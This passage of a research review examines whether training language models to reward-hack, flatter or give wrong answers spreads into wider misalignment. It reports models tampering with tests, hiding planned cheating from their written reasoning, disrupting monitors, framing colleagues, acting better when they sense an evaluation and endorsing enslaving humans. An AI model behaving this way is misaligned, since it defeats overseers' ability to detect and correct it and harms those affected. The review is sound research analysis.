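- direct questions about alignment, which can lead a model to discuss its self-preservation or autonomy;
- a scenario in which the model can interfere with a planned monitoring system that would expose its misbehaviour;
- a scenario in which it can frame a colleague for breaking the rules, after learning that this would give the firm's AI a larger role.

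*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used versions of both scenarios in a replication with Llama-3.3-70B. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned than models trained with the loopholes closed.

The results from Golechha and colleagues varied much more from test to test. In the table, β is the strength of the KL penalty, which discourages the model from changing too much during training. The prompted runs are those with the most egregious misalignment, and the document runs are all those that learned to cheat.

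| Setting and model | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting the monitor | Framing a colleague | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo-7B, β = 0 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompted, Olmo-7B, β = 0.02 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 4.3% |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS-20B, β = 0 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompted, Olmo-32B, β = 0 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% | 6.4% |
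| Documents, Olmo-7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| Documents, Olmo-7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Documents, Olmo-32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Documents, Olmo-32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |

The aggregates match the sum of the four scores divided by six, as if the two dropped tests counted as zeros. A plain average of the four would be 50% larger, raising the highest aggregate from 12.8% to about 19%. This doesn't affect comparisons between runs, but it does affect comparisons with other studies.

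An aggregate score also hides differences between the tests. In the first Olmo-7B run with documents, the framing scenario accounts for 65 of the 77 points in the sum, and the other three tests average only 4%. The second run has a lower aggregate even though it did worse on those three tests. The two runs differ only in their random starting point, yet their framing results are 26 percentage points apart, so the result of a single run can be misleading.

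Most models in the prompted setting did worse than the no-hack baselines on the monitor and framing scenarios, while GPT-OSS-120B barely changed. In the document setting, Olmo-32B's aggregate score was clearly above its baseline. Olmo-7B scored higher, but the evidence for it is weaker because its baseline also drifted somewhat towards misalignment. Framing rose significantly in both models.

The documents alone raised the aggregate in Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any RL, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues did not see in their model. Comparing the final models with the original ones would therefore mix the effect of training on documents about reward hacking with the effect of reward hacking itself.

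Because of a configuration error, Golechha and colleagues also ran a third setting, in which models that had been trained on the documents received the prompts describing the loopholes. All four models learned to cheat. The aggregate reached 14.8% in one Olmo-7B run, where the model framed the colleague 71% of the time, but it decreased significantly in GPT-OSS-120B.

The kind of misbehaviour that spilled over depended on the model. Olmo-7B mostly framed the colleague. GPT-OSS-20B more often disrupted the monitor, in 18% of cases in the prompted setting and 14% in the accidental one, and framed the colleague in only 4% and 0%. If cheating pushed every model towards the same bad character, we would expect them to misbehave in more similar ways. The models may associate cheating with different characters, or they may understand the scenarios differently. The second explanation is hard to rule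 out with models this small.

### What the KL penalty changes

Developers often want RL to change what a model achieves without making its writing strange. A KL penalty helps by comparing the model with a reference copy, usually the model as it was before RL. In simplified form, training then maximizes

reward − β × KL.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, researchers have the trained model write an answer and, for each word, take ln(p/r), where p is the probability the trained model gave the word and r is the probability the reference copy would have given it. They add these values up for each answer, then average the totals over many answers. The KL is zero if the two models behave identically, and β sets how heavily differences count.

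Suppose the trained model starts its reasoning with the word "cheat" half the time, while the reference copy does so once in a thousand. Each use of the word adds ln(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2, to the sum. With β = 0.02, that is a penalty of about 0.12. The cheating code is penalized too, but it earns the reward for passing the tests. If the model can write the code without announcing it first, it can avoid the extra penalty by reasoning as the reference copy would and still get the reward.

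Something like this happened in Olmo-32B. Without a penalty, the model discussed the loophole in its written reasoning and then used it. With a penalty of β = 0.02, it wrote as if it were solving the problem honestly but still used the loophole, despite instructions to make its reasoning match its output. Golechha and colleagues also found more misalignment when the model reasoned openly. UK AISI later repeated the comparison and found misalignment about three times as high in models whose reasoning openly stated the hack.

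Golechha and colleagues suspect that the models with hidden reasoning have memorized the trick. The same three loopholes work on every problem, so a model can learn to insert one without reasoning about it. A reader of their post tested a released model by deleting its reasoning before it wrote its code, and it still cheated in 20 out of 20 samples. A memorized trick might teach the model little about itself, whereas a model that keeps writing that it is going to cheat is training on descriptions of itself as a cheat. This explanation would fit the persona account.

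Another possible explanation is that misalignment is harder to detect in a model that doesn't reveal its aims. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that hidden reasoning may have lowered their scores. A strong penalty can also reduce the cheating itself. Among Olmo-32B runs with different prompts and penalties, the highest aggregate score was 8.6%, in a run without a penalty. A run with the same style of prompt and a penalty of β = 0.1 scored 4.4%. Cheating developed most consistently at low values of β, so the second model may have cheated less.

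The penalty also complicates the comparison with the controls. In the prompted setting, the no-hack baselines had a penalty (β = 0.02), but three of the four runs in the table didn't, so those three differ from the baselines in both the loopholes and the penalty. Golechha and colleagues told a reader that Olmo-7B didn't learn to cheat without a penalty, although a caption in their post describes similar cheating rates with and without one. If the reply is correct, cheating explains little of what Olmo-7B did in the prompted setting, because the run without a penalty scored 4.0%, almost the same as the 4.3% with one.

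### Cheating learned by RL alone

In both of Golechha and colleagues' main settings, the models had information about the loopholes before RL began. Yudelson and Ivanov instead let their models find the loopholes themselves. They trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on varied coding tasks without a KL penalty.

The researchers also designed one group of tasks so that no single trick would work throughout, hoping the models would have to reason about each problem. But GPT-OSS-120B found a way to replace a program that the tests relied on, so that the tests reported success whatever the code did. This is close to reward tampering, but because the training rewarded it, it is an extreme case of the target trait rather than evidence of spillover.

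Both models began to cheat often, and the habit carried over to new tasks. They cheated more on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems whose faulty tests an honest solution can't pass, and in a chess game against a strong computer opponent. But the transfer was uneven. In unfamiliar settings, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. In one maze task, they could have earned more by exploiting the file that calculated their reward. They usually didn't look for it, though they exploited it the few times they found it.

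Beyond cheating, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no change. Misaligned answers to the open-ended questions stayed at around 1%. In tests with Petri, a tool in which one model holds long conversations with another to draw out bad behaviour, GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant difference after training. Scores on the six tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues were close to zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes disrupted the monitor. It had also done so before training, so the disruption is not evidence of spillover.

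This null result is informative because both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov repeated Betley and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning. The null result also limits what the KL findings can explain. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" before it cheated, so open reasoning about a hack isn't enough to produce misalignment. Golechha and colleagues also found that cheating had little effect on GPT-OSS-120B, so the two teams broadly agree about this model.

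Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of useful tricks and a mild preference for using them, but not a general drive to maximize reward or a bad character. They consider several reasons why MacDiarmid and colleagues saw much more spillover.

The documents may matter because a model that has read thousands of articles about reward hacking may treat many different exploits as one kind of behaviour and associate it with malice, whereas a model might learn each exploit as a separate skill if it stumbles on them during RL. However, MacDiarmid et al. and Golechha et al. both found misalignment in prompted settings without documents, which is evidence against this explanation. The prompts also described the loopholes, though, so they could have led the models to make the same connection.

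The variety of exploits is another possible explanation, but the two teams guess that it has opposite effects. Golechha and colleagues suggest that varied loopholes would produce more misalignment, because a model that can't memorize a few tricks would have to learn a general tendency to seek reward. Yudelson and Ivanov used varied loopholes and found less misalignment. They suggest that a model with only a few tricks may come to represent itself as a reward hacker, while a model with many may only learn which trick works on which task. They give this explanation little weight because they doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's. Settling the question would require an experiment that varies only the number of loopholes.

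The training may also have been too weak. Kimi K2.5 was harder to train than GPT-OSS-120B and was less likely to cheat at the start. Near the end of its training, GPT-OSS-120B began to put random text into a small share of its answers. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded that part of the run, but they note that the underlying problem could have affected earlier stages less visibly.

Differences in what models associate with cheating could also explain the results. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may not connect reward hacking with immorality as strongly as Claude does. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post adds that recent pretraining data contains many examples of coding assistants that cheat but are otherwise harmless. A model that learns to cheat might take on the character of such an assistant instead of that of a villain. The commenter thinks this could apply to Kimi K2.5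 but probably not to GPT-OSS. One way to test the idea is to give the same training to models with older pretraining data, which should become more hostile if it is right.

### Whether the tests miss hostility

A low score on a hostility test is most informative when the same test can detect hostility in the same model. Wang and colleagues' test can do this for GPT-4o, and supervised fine-tuning provides a similar check for GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5. The check is much less reassuring for Olmo, because when Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-32B on insecure code, the aggregate score rose by only about 4 points and the scores on the open-ended and alignment questions hardly moved. Those questions may not detect much in smaller open models, so the 1 to 4% on open-ended questions in the table is weak evidence that cheating did not make Olmo hostile.

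Their judge could also have understated misalignment. The original judges had flagged confused or garbled answers as misaligned, so Golechha and colleagues replaced them with Claude Opus 4.6 and a strict rubric that flags an answer only for clear signs such as evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm. All other answers count as aligned, including gibberish. This removes false alarms, but if RL makes a model less coherent, its measured misalignment rate can fall because more of its answers make no sense.

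A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. Golechha and colleagues added 24 opening statements to the prompts for a misaligned Olmo-32B model. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation reduced misalignment more than telling it to act ethically. In the monitor scenario, some answers contained explicit reasoning about being in a test, and all of those answers were acceptable. If models can sometimes recognize a test without any hint, misalignment scores from ordinary tests will be too low. Golechha and colleagues are cautious about this because they tried only two models and used small samples. In the other model, which didn't cheat, the same kind of statement slightly increased misalignment.

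A high score on the framing scenario isn't necessarily a sign of hostility. Harming an innocent person is serious whatever the motive, but the model also stands to gain a larger role by doing it. A model that has learned to pursue measurable rewards by any available means could frame a colleague to get that role, without aiming to hurt anyone. The open-ended questions offer no such reward, which might explain why Olmo-7B scored 65% on the framing scenario and 2.5% on the questions. But Yudelson and Ivanov's models became more inclined to seek reward and still scored close to zero on the same family of tests, so reward seeking can't be the whole explanation. A version of the scenario in which the model gains nothing would help distinguish reward seeking from hostility.

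Hostility could also be confined to situations that resemble the training. Another commenter asked Yudelson and Ivanov whether they had looked for misalignment in coding contexts or with the prompts used in training. Tests that use only general questions would miss such hostility, much as an ordinary test would miss the model that became misaligned only when its trigger was present.

Selective publication would bias the evidence the other way. A third commenter said that several groups had tried and failed to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack rewards through RL, some of them before MacDiarmid and colleagues published their results, and that these failures went unpublished. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but if it is true, the published experiments overstate how often cheating makes a model hostile.

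## Whether sycophancy spreads beyond pleasing the user

Sycophancy can work much like reward hacking. When the reward depends on people's approval, a model can earn it by telling them what they want to hear instead of doing good work. Sycophancy was also one of the milder steps in the training that, according to second-hand accounts, ended in some reward tampering. But an agreeable model isn't necessarily dangerous in other ways, and sycophancy may not be a single trait.

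Sycophancy covers at least three behaviours. A model can flatter the user, for example by calling an ordinary question brilliant. It can agree with a false claim, such as that 7 + 5 is 13, even though it answers correctly when nobody suggests a wrong answer. It can also abandon a correct answer because the user objects. If these behaviours rise and fall together, training that increases one should increase the others, and we could use a test for one to estimate all three.

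### Flattery, agreement and giving in

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for flattery and agreement in the internal activity of several open models. They wrote arithmetic and simple factual questions in which the user proposes a right or wrong answer, and kept only those the model could answer correctly on its own. They calculated separate directions for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims, and praising the user. Each direction is the model's average activity on examples of the behaviour minus its average activity on other examples.

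In Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity dropped to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered in later layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions in every layer.

A model could still use separate directions together, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also changed the model's activity while it was answering. They replaced the activity h at a layer with h + αw, where w is the direction for a behaviour and α sets the strength. If a single mechanism produced all sycophancy, strengthening one direction should raise the other behaviours too. The table gives the average change across each model's layers, in percentage points.

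| Model | Direction strengthened | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The other behaviours mostly changed very little. The exception was in Llama-3.1-8B, where strengthening the praise direction shifted at least one kind of agreement by 7.9 points. That is much smaller than the 38.8-point change in praise, but larger than the effect of the false-agreement direction on false agreement itself. So the behaviours are only partly separate, at least in that model.

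The data may also make the behaviours look more separate than they usually are. Vennemeyer and colleagues created their examples of praise by adding compliments to answers, regardless of whether the answers were right, and they acknowledge that they had no naturalistic test for praise. In real conversations, flattery and agreement may often occur together.

SYCON-Bench tests whether a model gives in under pressure, using conversations in which a user pushes a false belief over several turns. Strengthening the agreement direction made Qwen3-30B give in about a quarter of a turn earlier and left praise unchanged. But this direction was calculated afresh from SYCON-Bench conversations, so the result doesn't show whether agreeing with a wrong sum and giving in after an argument rely on the same mechanism.

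In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect sycophancy in Llama 3.2-3B. Their five sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. A probe trained on one dataset worked well on others in its cluster but poorly on those outside it. Five deception datasets showed no such clusters. A check with Llama 3-8B broadly supported the results.

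The sycophancy datasets were small, with 84 to 160 training examples and 22 to 40 test examples each, so the probes may have learned quirks of the data instead of the behaviour. Mahadik and Skapars found some evidence of this. They had the model answer questions as sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and as blunt ones, such as a critic. When they restricted the probes to the few directions that best captured the differences among these characters, transfer between the clusters improved, so the clusters may share something that an ordinary probe misses. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters are distinct states of the model or a product of their method.

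Neither experiment trained models to be sycophantic. The fact that flattery and agreement can be adjusted separately doesn't mean that training will change them separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a direction calculated from mixed examples can shift several forms of sycophancy at once, and fine-tuning on mixed examples probably does the same.

### Models trained to be sycophantic

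Su and colleagues used such a mixture to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. In addition to their evil character, they trained a sycophantic one and a hallucinating one. GPT-5 answered the same questions in all three characters, giving 6,000 answers per character in each of three domains. Because the questions were the same, differences between the trained models should come from how the answers were written.

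The instructions for the sycophantic character included both excessive flattery and servile agreement, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The answers may also contain little bad advice. In an example from Su and colleagues, a user asks about ankle pain after cold showers. The sycophantic answer praises the user's intelligence at length but gives plausible causes and recommends seeing a health professional. Training on answers like this is unlikely to make a model malicious.

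Su and colleagues measured each trait by having a judge model assign a probability to every score from 0 to 100, then averaging the scores weighted by those probabilities. Like the evil character, the other two characters carried over from one domain to the rest, and their traits came through much more strongly. This only shows the target trait appearing more widely, though, and another version of the experiment is more revealing.

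In that version, each training set had 500 questions that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and were answered in one character. The set also included the same questions without the trigger, with ordinary answers. After training, the trigger sharply raised the targeted trait while the other traits stayed low. A model could become sycophantic without becoming noticeably more evil or more prone to hallucinate. This is good evidence against the idea that any bad trait brings on all the others, but Su and colleagues report the result only for health questions, which may give a model few chances to answer maliciously.

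They also tested whether the models trained without a trigger would help with 100 harmful requests. They framed the requests to suit the trained character and counted only answers that gave usable harmful content.

| Character | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 76% | 81% |
| Hallucinating | 72% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 56% | 45% |

The original models complied with at most 1% of requests under the same framings. Sycophancy training therefore seems to have made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, though the other two characters had a larger effect. Sycophancy may not explain the whole rise, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals whatever its content, and Su and colleagues don't report this test for copies fine-tuned on ordinary good answers. The comparison between characters is also imperfect because the framings differed.

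The hallucinating models complied with harmful requests about as often as the evil ones, even though inventing facts requires no malice. This suggests that the test measures a general loss of resistance to such requests more than a desire to cause harm. The sycophantic models may even have complied out of sycophancy, since a user who asks for harmful instructions will be pleased to get them.

*Spillover model organism*, a page by cds-jb on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a small experiment that trained Qwen3-14B on 48 synthetic documents endorsing telling users what they want to hear. On test questions that ranged from agreeing with opinions to helping users harm others, the model gave the sycophantic answer with an average probability of 0.30. The probability was only 0.03 on the topics furthest from the training, but it was also just 0.15 on the closest topics, so it must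 have peaked in between rather than fading steadily as intended. The page also gives no scores for the original Qwen3-14B, so this is weak evidence that sycophancy stops short of serious harm.

### Whether sycophantic models become hostile

A model can help with a harmful request because it goes along with the user, without showing hostility towards anyone. Researchers therefore need to test for hostility directly to find out whether sycophancy training produces it.

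Su and colleagues only partly tested whether sycophancy spreads to other traits. In their trigger experiment, the score for evil stayed low when the trigger brought out sycophancy. But they report their separate misalignment score, which measures malicious or illegal intent across a varied set of questions, only for the evil models and those trained on wrong advice, not for the sycophantic models.

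Hunter and colleagues tested more traits, 24 in all, including sycophancy, spitefulness and punitiveness. Sycophancy rose in every model and with every method they tried. To see which traits rise and fall together, they used factor analysis, which describes many traits in terms of a few underlying factors. A trait's loading on a factor is roughly its correlation with that factor.

Sycophancy had a loading of 0.73 on a factor that also includes narcissism (0.86), claiming to be superintelligent (0.85), risk-seeking (0.83) and power-seeking (0.81). About 53% of the variation in sycophancy (0.73 squared) is shared with this factor. Spitefulness and punitiveness load mainly on a different factor, in the opposite direction from agreeableness and caring about the user. All three models tested showed this grouping.

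Sycophancy tends to go with grandiosity and a desire for power, but not especially with spite. Power-seeking is still a serious fault, even in a friendly model. These traits may be linked because they all involve overstatement. For example, a model that tells users their risky plans are bound to succeed could score highly for both sycophancy and a taste for risk.

The factor analysis can't isolate the effect of sycophancy training because it pools models that Hunter and colleagues trained or prompted towards many different traits. Sycophancy and power-seeking might correlate mainly because training on narcissism raises both, in which case training on sycophancy could have little effect on power-seeking.

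The grouping also differs from what human psychology would suggest. In people, ingratiation is often a tactic of manipulators, who score low on honesty and humility. Hunter and colleagues therefore expected sycophancy to have a strong negative link with their honesty-humility trait. Instead, that trait loads mainly on a third factor, with cooperation and rule-based ethics. This weakens the comparison between a sycophantic model and a human manipulator, although traits on different factors can still be related.

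None of these experiments shows that sycophancy training makes a model hostile, but the evidence that it doesn't is thinner than the evidence for reward hacking. Neither Su and colleagues nor Hunter and colleagues report how a model trained only on sycophancy answers the open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used to find emergent misalignment.

Testing only how a model treats its user might not be enough, because a model trained to please users is unlikely to threaten them and might direct any hostility at other people. A better test would include users who are angry with a colleague or want revenge on an ex-partner. Researchers could compare a model that simply agrees with these users against one that proposes cruelty nobody asked for. They would also need one training set that combines flattery with sound advice and another that agrees with false claims, because the second teaches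 a model to mislead people and the first may not.

### Training for warmth

Developers often try to make a model warm, though they rarely try to make it sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether training for warmth has side effects. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten data.

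To check that the training worked, the researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how much more likely a reply was after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said". All five models became warmer and made more mistakes. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on general trivia.

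Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks or false beliefs to the same questions. The gap between the warm and original models depended on what the user said.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

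Sadness had a large effect, while anger and happiness had no significant effect. The model seems to soften the truth for someone who is upset, as people often do.

Warm models made 11 points more errors when the user stated a false belief, but they already made 6.8 points more when the user expressed no belief. Only about 4 of the 11 points therefore come from agreeing with false claims. The rest is a general loss of accuracy, which training on warm replies caused even though those replies were supposed to keep the original content.

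Some published summaries also make the effect sound larger than these averages do. According to the abstract, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, which must refer to particular models or conditions. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in their announcement that warm chatbots were 40% more likely to validate false beliefs. That is a relative increase, so the increase in percentage points could be much smaller.

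The controls are better than in most experiments on sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B and Llama-70B on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, neutral style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' mistakes. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B's general knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. Warm replies were shorter, but errors still rose by about 7 points after adjusting for length.

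Simply telling Qwen-32B and Llama-70B to be warm also increased errors, by up to 14 and 12 points when users stated false beliefs, though less consistently than fine-tuning did. Since the instruction leaves the model's parameters unchanged, damage to earlier training can't explain the increase. A more natural explanation is that the models learned from human writing that warm people avoid saying unwelcome things.

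This spillover did not extend to harmful requests, which warm models refused about as often as the originals did. This contrasts with Su and colleagues' results for sycophantic models, but they framed their test requests to suit the trained character. The training also differs, since a warm reply need not flatter the user or agree with everything. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't report a test for hostility.

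Hunter and colleagues' factor analysis complicates the link between kindness and sycophancy, because it groups caring about the user with agreeableness and sycophancy with narcissism. A warm style can apparently make a model more sycophantic even though sycophancy and care for the user don't cluster together across many kinds of training. Perhaps the judge gave credit for care only when an answer served the user's interests, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues trained mainly for tone.

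### Sycophancy from neutral data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a model can become more sycophantic when trained on data with no visible connection to sycophancy. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, one answer is marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

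A model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, and a simulated user then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from a mild "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model gave in and switched to a wrong answer. For Olmo-3-7B, it was 12% before DPO and 32% after.

Much of the DPO data was meant to teach quality by pairing chosen answers from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with rejected answers from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in under pressure. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

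Reversing the labels is an unusually good control because it keeps the prompts, the answers and the amount of training the same. It turns a large rise after DPO into a fall, which drift can't explain, though drift might explain a rise on its own.

The mathematics of DPO helps explain the result. DPO implicitly gives an answer y the reward

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. If one model C writes all the chosen answers and another model R writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)). Here p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. An answer earns a high reward if C is much more likely to write it than R.

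C gives in under pressure more often than R. If their sycophancy rates are s_C and s_R, the pull towards sycophancy should be roughly ln(s_C / s_R). For the two Qwen models, this is ln(22.5), or about 3.1. Swapping the labels changes it to −3.1, and it would be 0 if both models gave in equally often. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with different pairs of answer-writers, and this quantity accounted for 76% of the variation in their sycophancy.

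The formula also suggests that the contrast between the two answers matters more than the chosen answers. When Blank and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as it did with DPO. Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO did. Blank and colleagues also rebuilt the DPO data for another model, Tülu-3-8B, using the same large and small Qwen models. Training on the rebuilt data more than doubled the model's sycophancy, whereas its original DPO data had slightly reduced it.

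The Olmo data contained almost no sycophancy to imitate. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. A judge model found agreement with the user's position in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the change didn't reduce sycophancy, which suggests the signal is spread thinly across the data.

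When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. The data therefore mostly rewarded correcting false claims, yet training on it made the model more likely to abandon its own correct answers. This fits the view that agreeing with false claims and giving in under pressure are partly separate, but doesn't prove it, because Blank and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained models became better at rejecting false claims in a first reply.

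The change could also be broader than sycophancy. The test used only questions the models had answered correctly, so every changed answer was a mistake. A model that had become more willing to reconsider after any objection would score badly on this test, but it might also correct more of its own errors. Repeating the challenges on questions the model gets wrong would help distinguish this broader change from sycophancy.

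## Whether training on wrong answers makes a model hostile

Training models to cheat has rarely made them hostile, and no experiment has shown that training them to be sycophantic does. Training on plainly bad answers, such as faulty code or dangerous medical advice, has produced much more open hostility, even when the answers never mention violence or power.

### Insecure code

The question goes back to *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, such as one for a function that copies a file. Each answer was code with a security hole that the assistant didn't mention. The model then wrote vulnerable code for more than 80% of new coding requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some of these answers said that AIs should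 enslave humans.

Betley and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and six on secure answers to the same requests. The secure-code copies showed no misalignment, and with this many copies the difference is unlikely to be an accident of one run. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o to accept harmful requests. That model complied with such requests far more often than the insecure-code model did but behaved better on a range of alignment tests, so the insecure-code model's hostility isn't just a result of refusing less.

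The effect was smaller in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where about 5% of answers were misaligned, or 7% when the questions used a coding format. A reader who sampled eight answers in that format found nothing wrong with any of them, which would happen more than half the time at a rate of 7%.

Insecure code could be a special case, because planting a hidden security hole is a well-known way to attack someone, whereas giving bad advice about car maintenance is not.

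### Wrong advice in eight domains

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. In one example, a user asks about nosebleeds after using a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna so that the body adapts. The subtly wrong answer recommends a daily low-dose aspirin beforehand, which sounds medical but would make bleeding worse.

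Wang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, three times per set. The wrong advice made the model misaligned to a similar degree in all eight domains, and the correct advice never did. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model told a user who needed quick money to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash. Training on insecure code had a weaker effect than training on wrong advice. They attribute this to how they generated the data and to the code models' habit of answering with code, which doesn't count as misaligned.

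The test overlaps with some of this training. Of its 44 questions, ten are about health, six are about dangerous activities, and four come from vulnerable users. If a model trained on wrong health advice gives a dangerous answer about a hangover, it is mostly doing what it learned to do. The judge is supposed to count only evil answers, but its instructions include "clearly destructive" suggestions, so some bad medical advice probably qualifies.

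Overlap can't explain the whole effect, though. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers to prompts from outside their training domains 27% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 35% after bad financial advice and 27% after bad sports advice. The test used 168 prompts, with eight answers to each.

Even so, hostility is more common on questions that resemble the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the centre of the training data in the model's internal representations before that training. The closer the question, the more evil the answers became after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues argue that the effect is ordinary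 generalization and that talk of an evil persona obscures this. Their result fits poorly with the strong form of the persona account, in which the model should act as a villain everywhere, but fits better with the weak form, in which the conversation also affects which character appears.

### Why subtle errors did slightly more damage

Subtly wrong advice made GPT-4o slightly more misaligned than obviously wrong advice did. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) found something similar in GPT-4o when only a small share of the training data was correct.

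Part of the gap in Wang and colleagues' results may come from their scoring. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers. The researchers removed these before scoring, including some that another judge would have called misaligned.

Obvious and subtle errors may also suggest different characters. Someone who says you should never see a doctor could be joking, while someone who gives plausible technical reasons for a dangerous treatment seems to be trying to mislead you. The results partly fit this, since models trained on obvious errors gave more joke answers. However, those models were also more likely to recommend illegal actions, so subtle errors did not make every kind of misbehaviour worse.

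Wrong answers within a single dataset also differ in their effects. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on Wang and colleagues' wrong career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the 44 questions were misaligned. They estimated how much each training example contributed to the misalignment by measuring how closely the change it pushed the model towards matched the change that would make the model more misaligned.

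To check the estimates, the researchers removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, 12 times for each selection. Misalignment fell to about 40% without the most influential fifth and rose to almost 55% without the least influential fifth. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. The examples whose advice a separate safety classifier rated most harmful were not reliably the most influential, and the influence ranking varied between models.

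### Rewarding wrong answers

When a model imitates wrong answers, it may also pick up whatever else is in them. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under instructions to be wrong, and its wording could have carried traces of ill will. Betley and colleagues showed that very faint traces can be enough. They had a model continue number sequences under instructions to be evil, and the numbers included some with bad associations, such as 666. They then trained another model on the numbers without the instructions, and it showed signs of emergent misalignment, although the effect depended heavily on the format of the questions.

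Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model for its own answers instead of training it on example answers. Wang and colleagues used RL to train copies of OpenAI's o3-mini on 6,000 prompts in each of four domains: code, health, law and car maintenance. A grader rewarded some copies for inaccurate advice or insecure code and others for accurate advice or secure code.

Misalignment increased during the wrong-answer runs, though more slowly than in supervised fine-tuning. Incoherence increased too, so the researchers used the last saved version of each model that stayed within their limits on incoherent answers. They found substantial misalignment in several domains, and none in the copies rewarded for good answers. In the health run, however, o3-mini never learned to earn a high reward for wrong answers and never became misaligned, so we can't tell from that run what successful training would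 have done.

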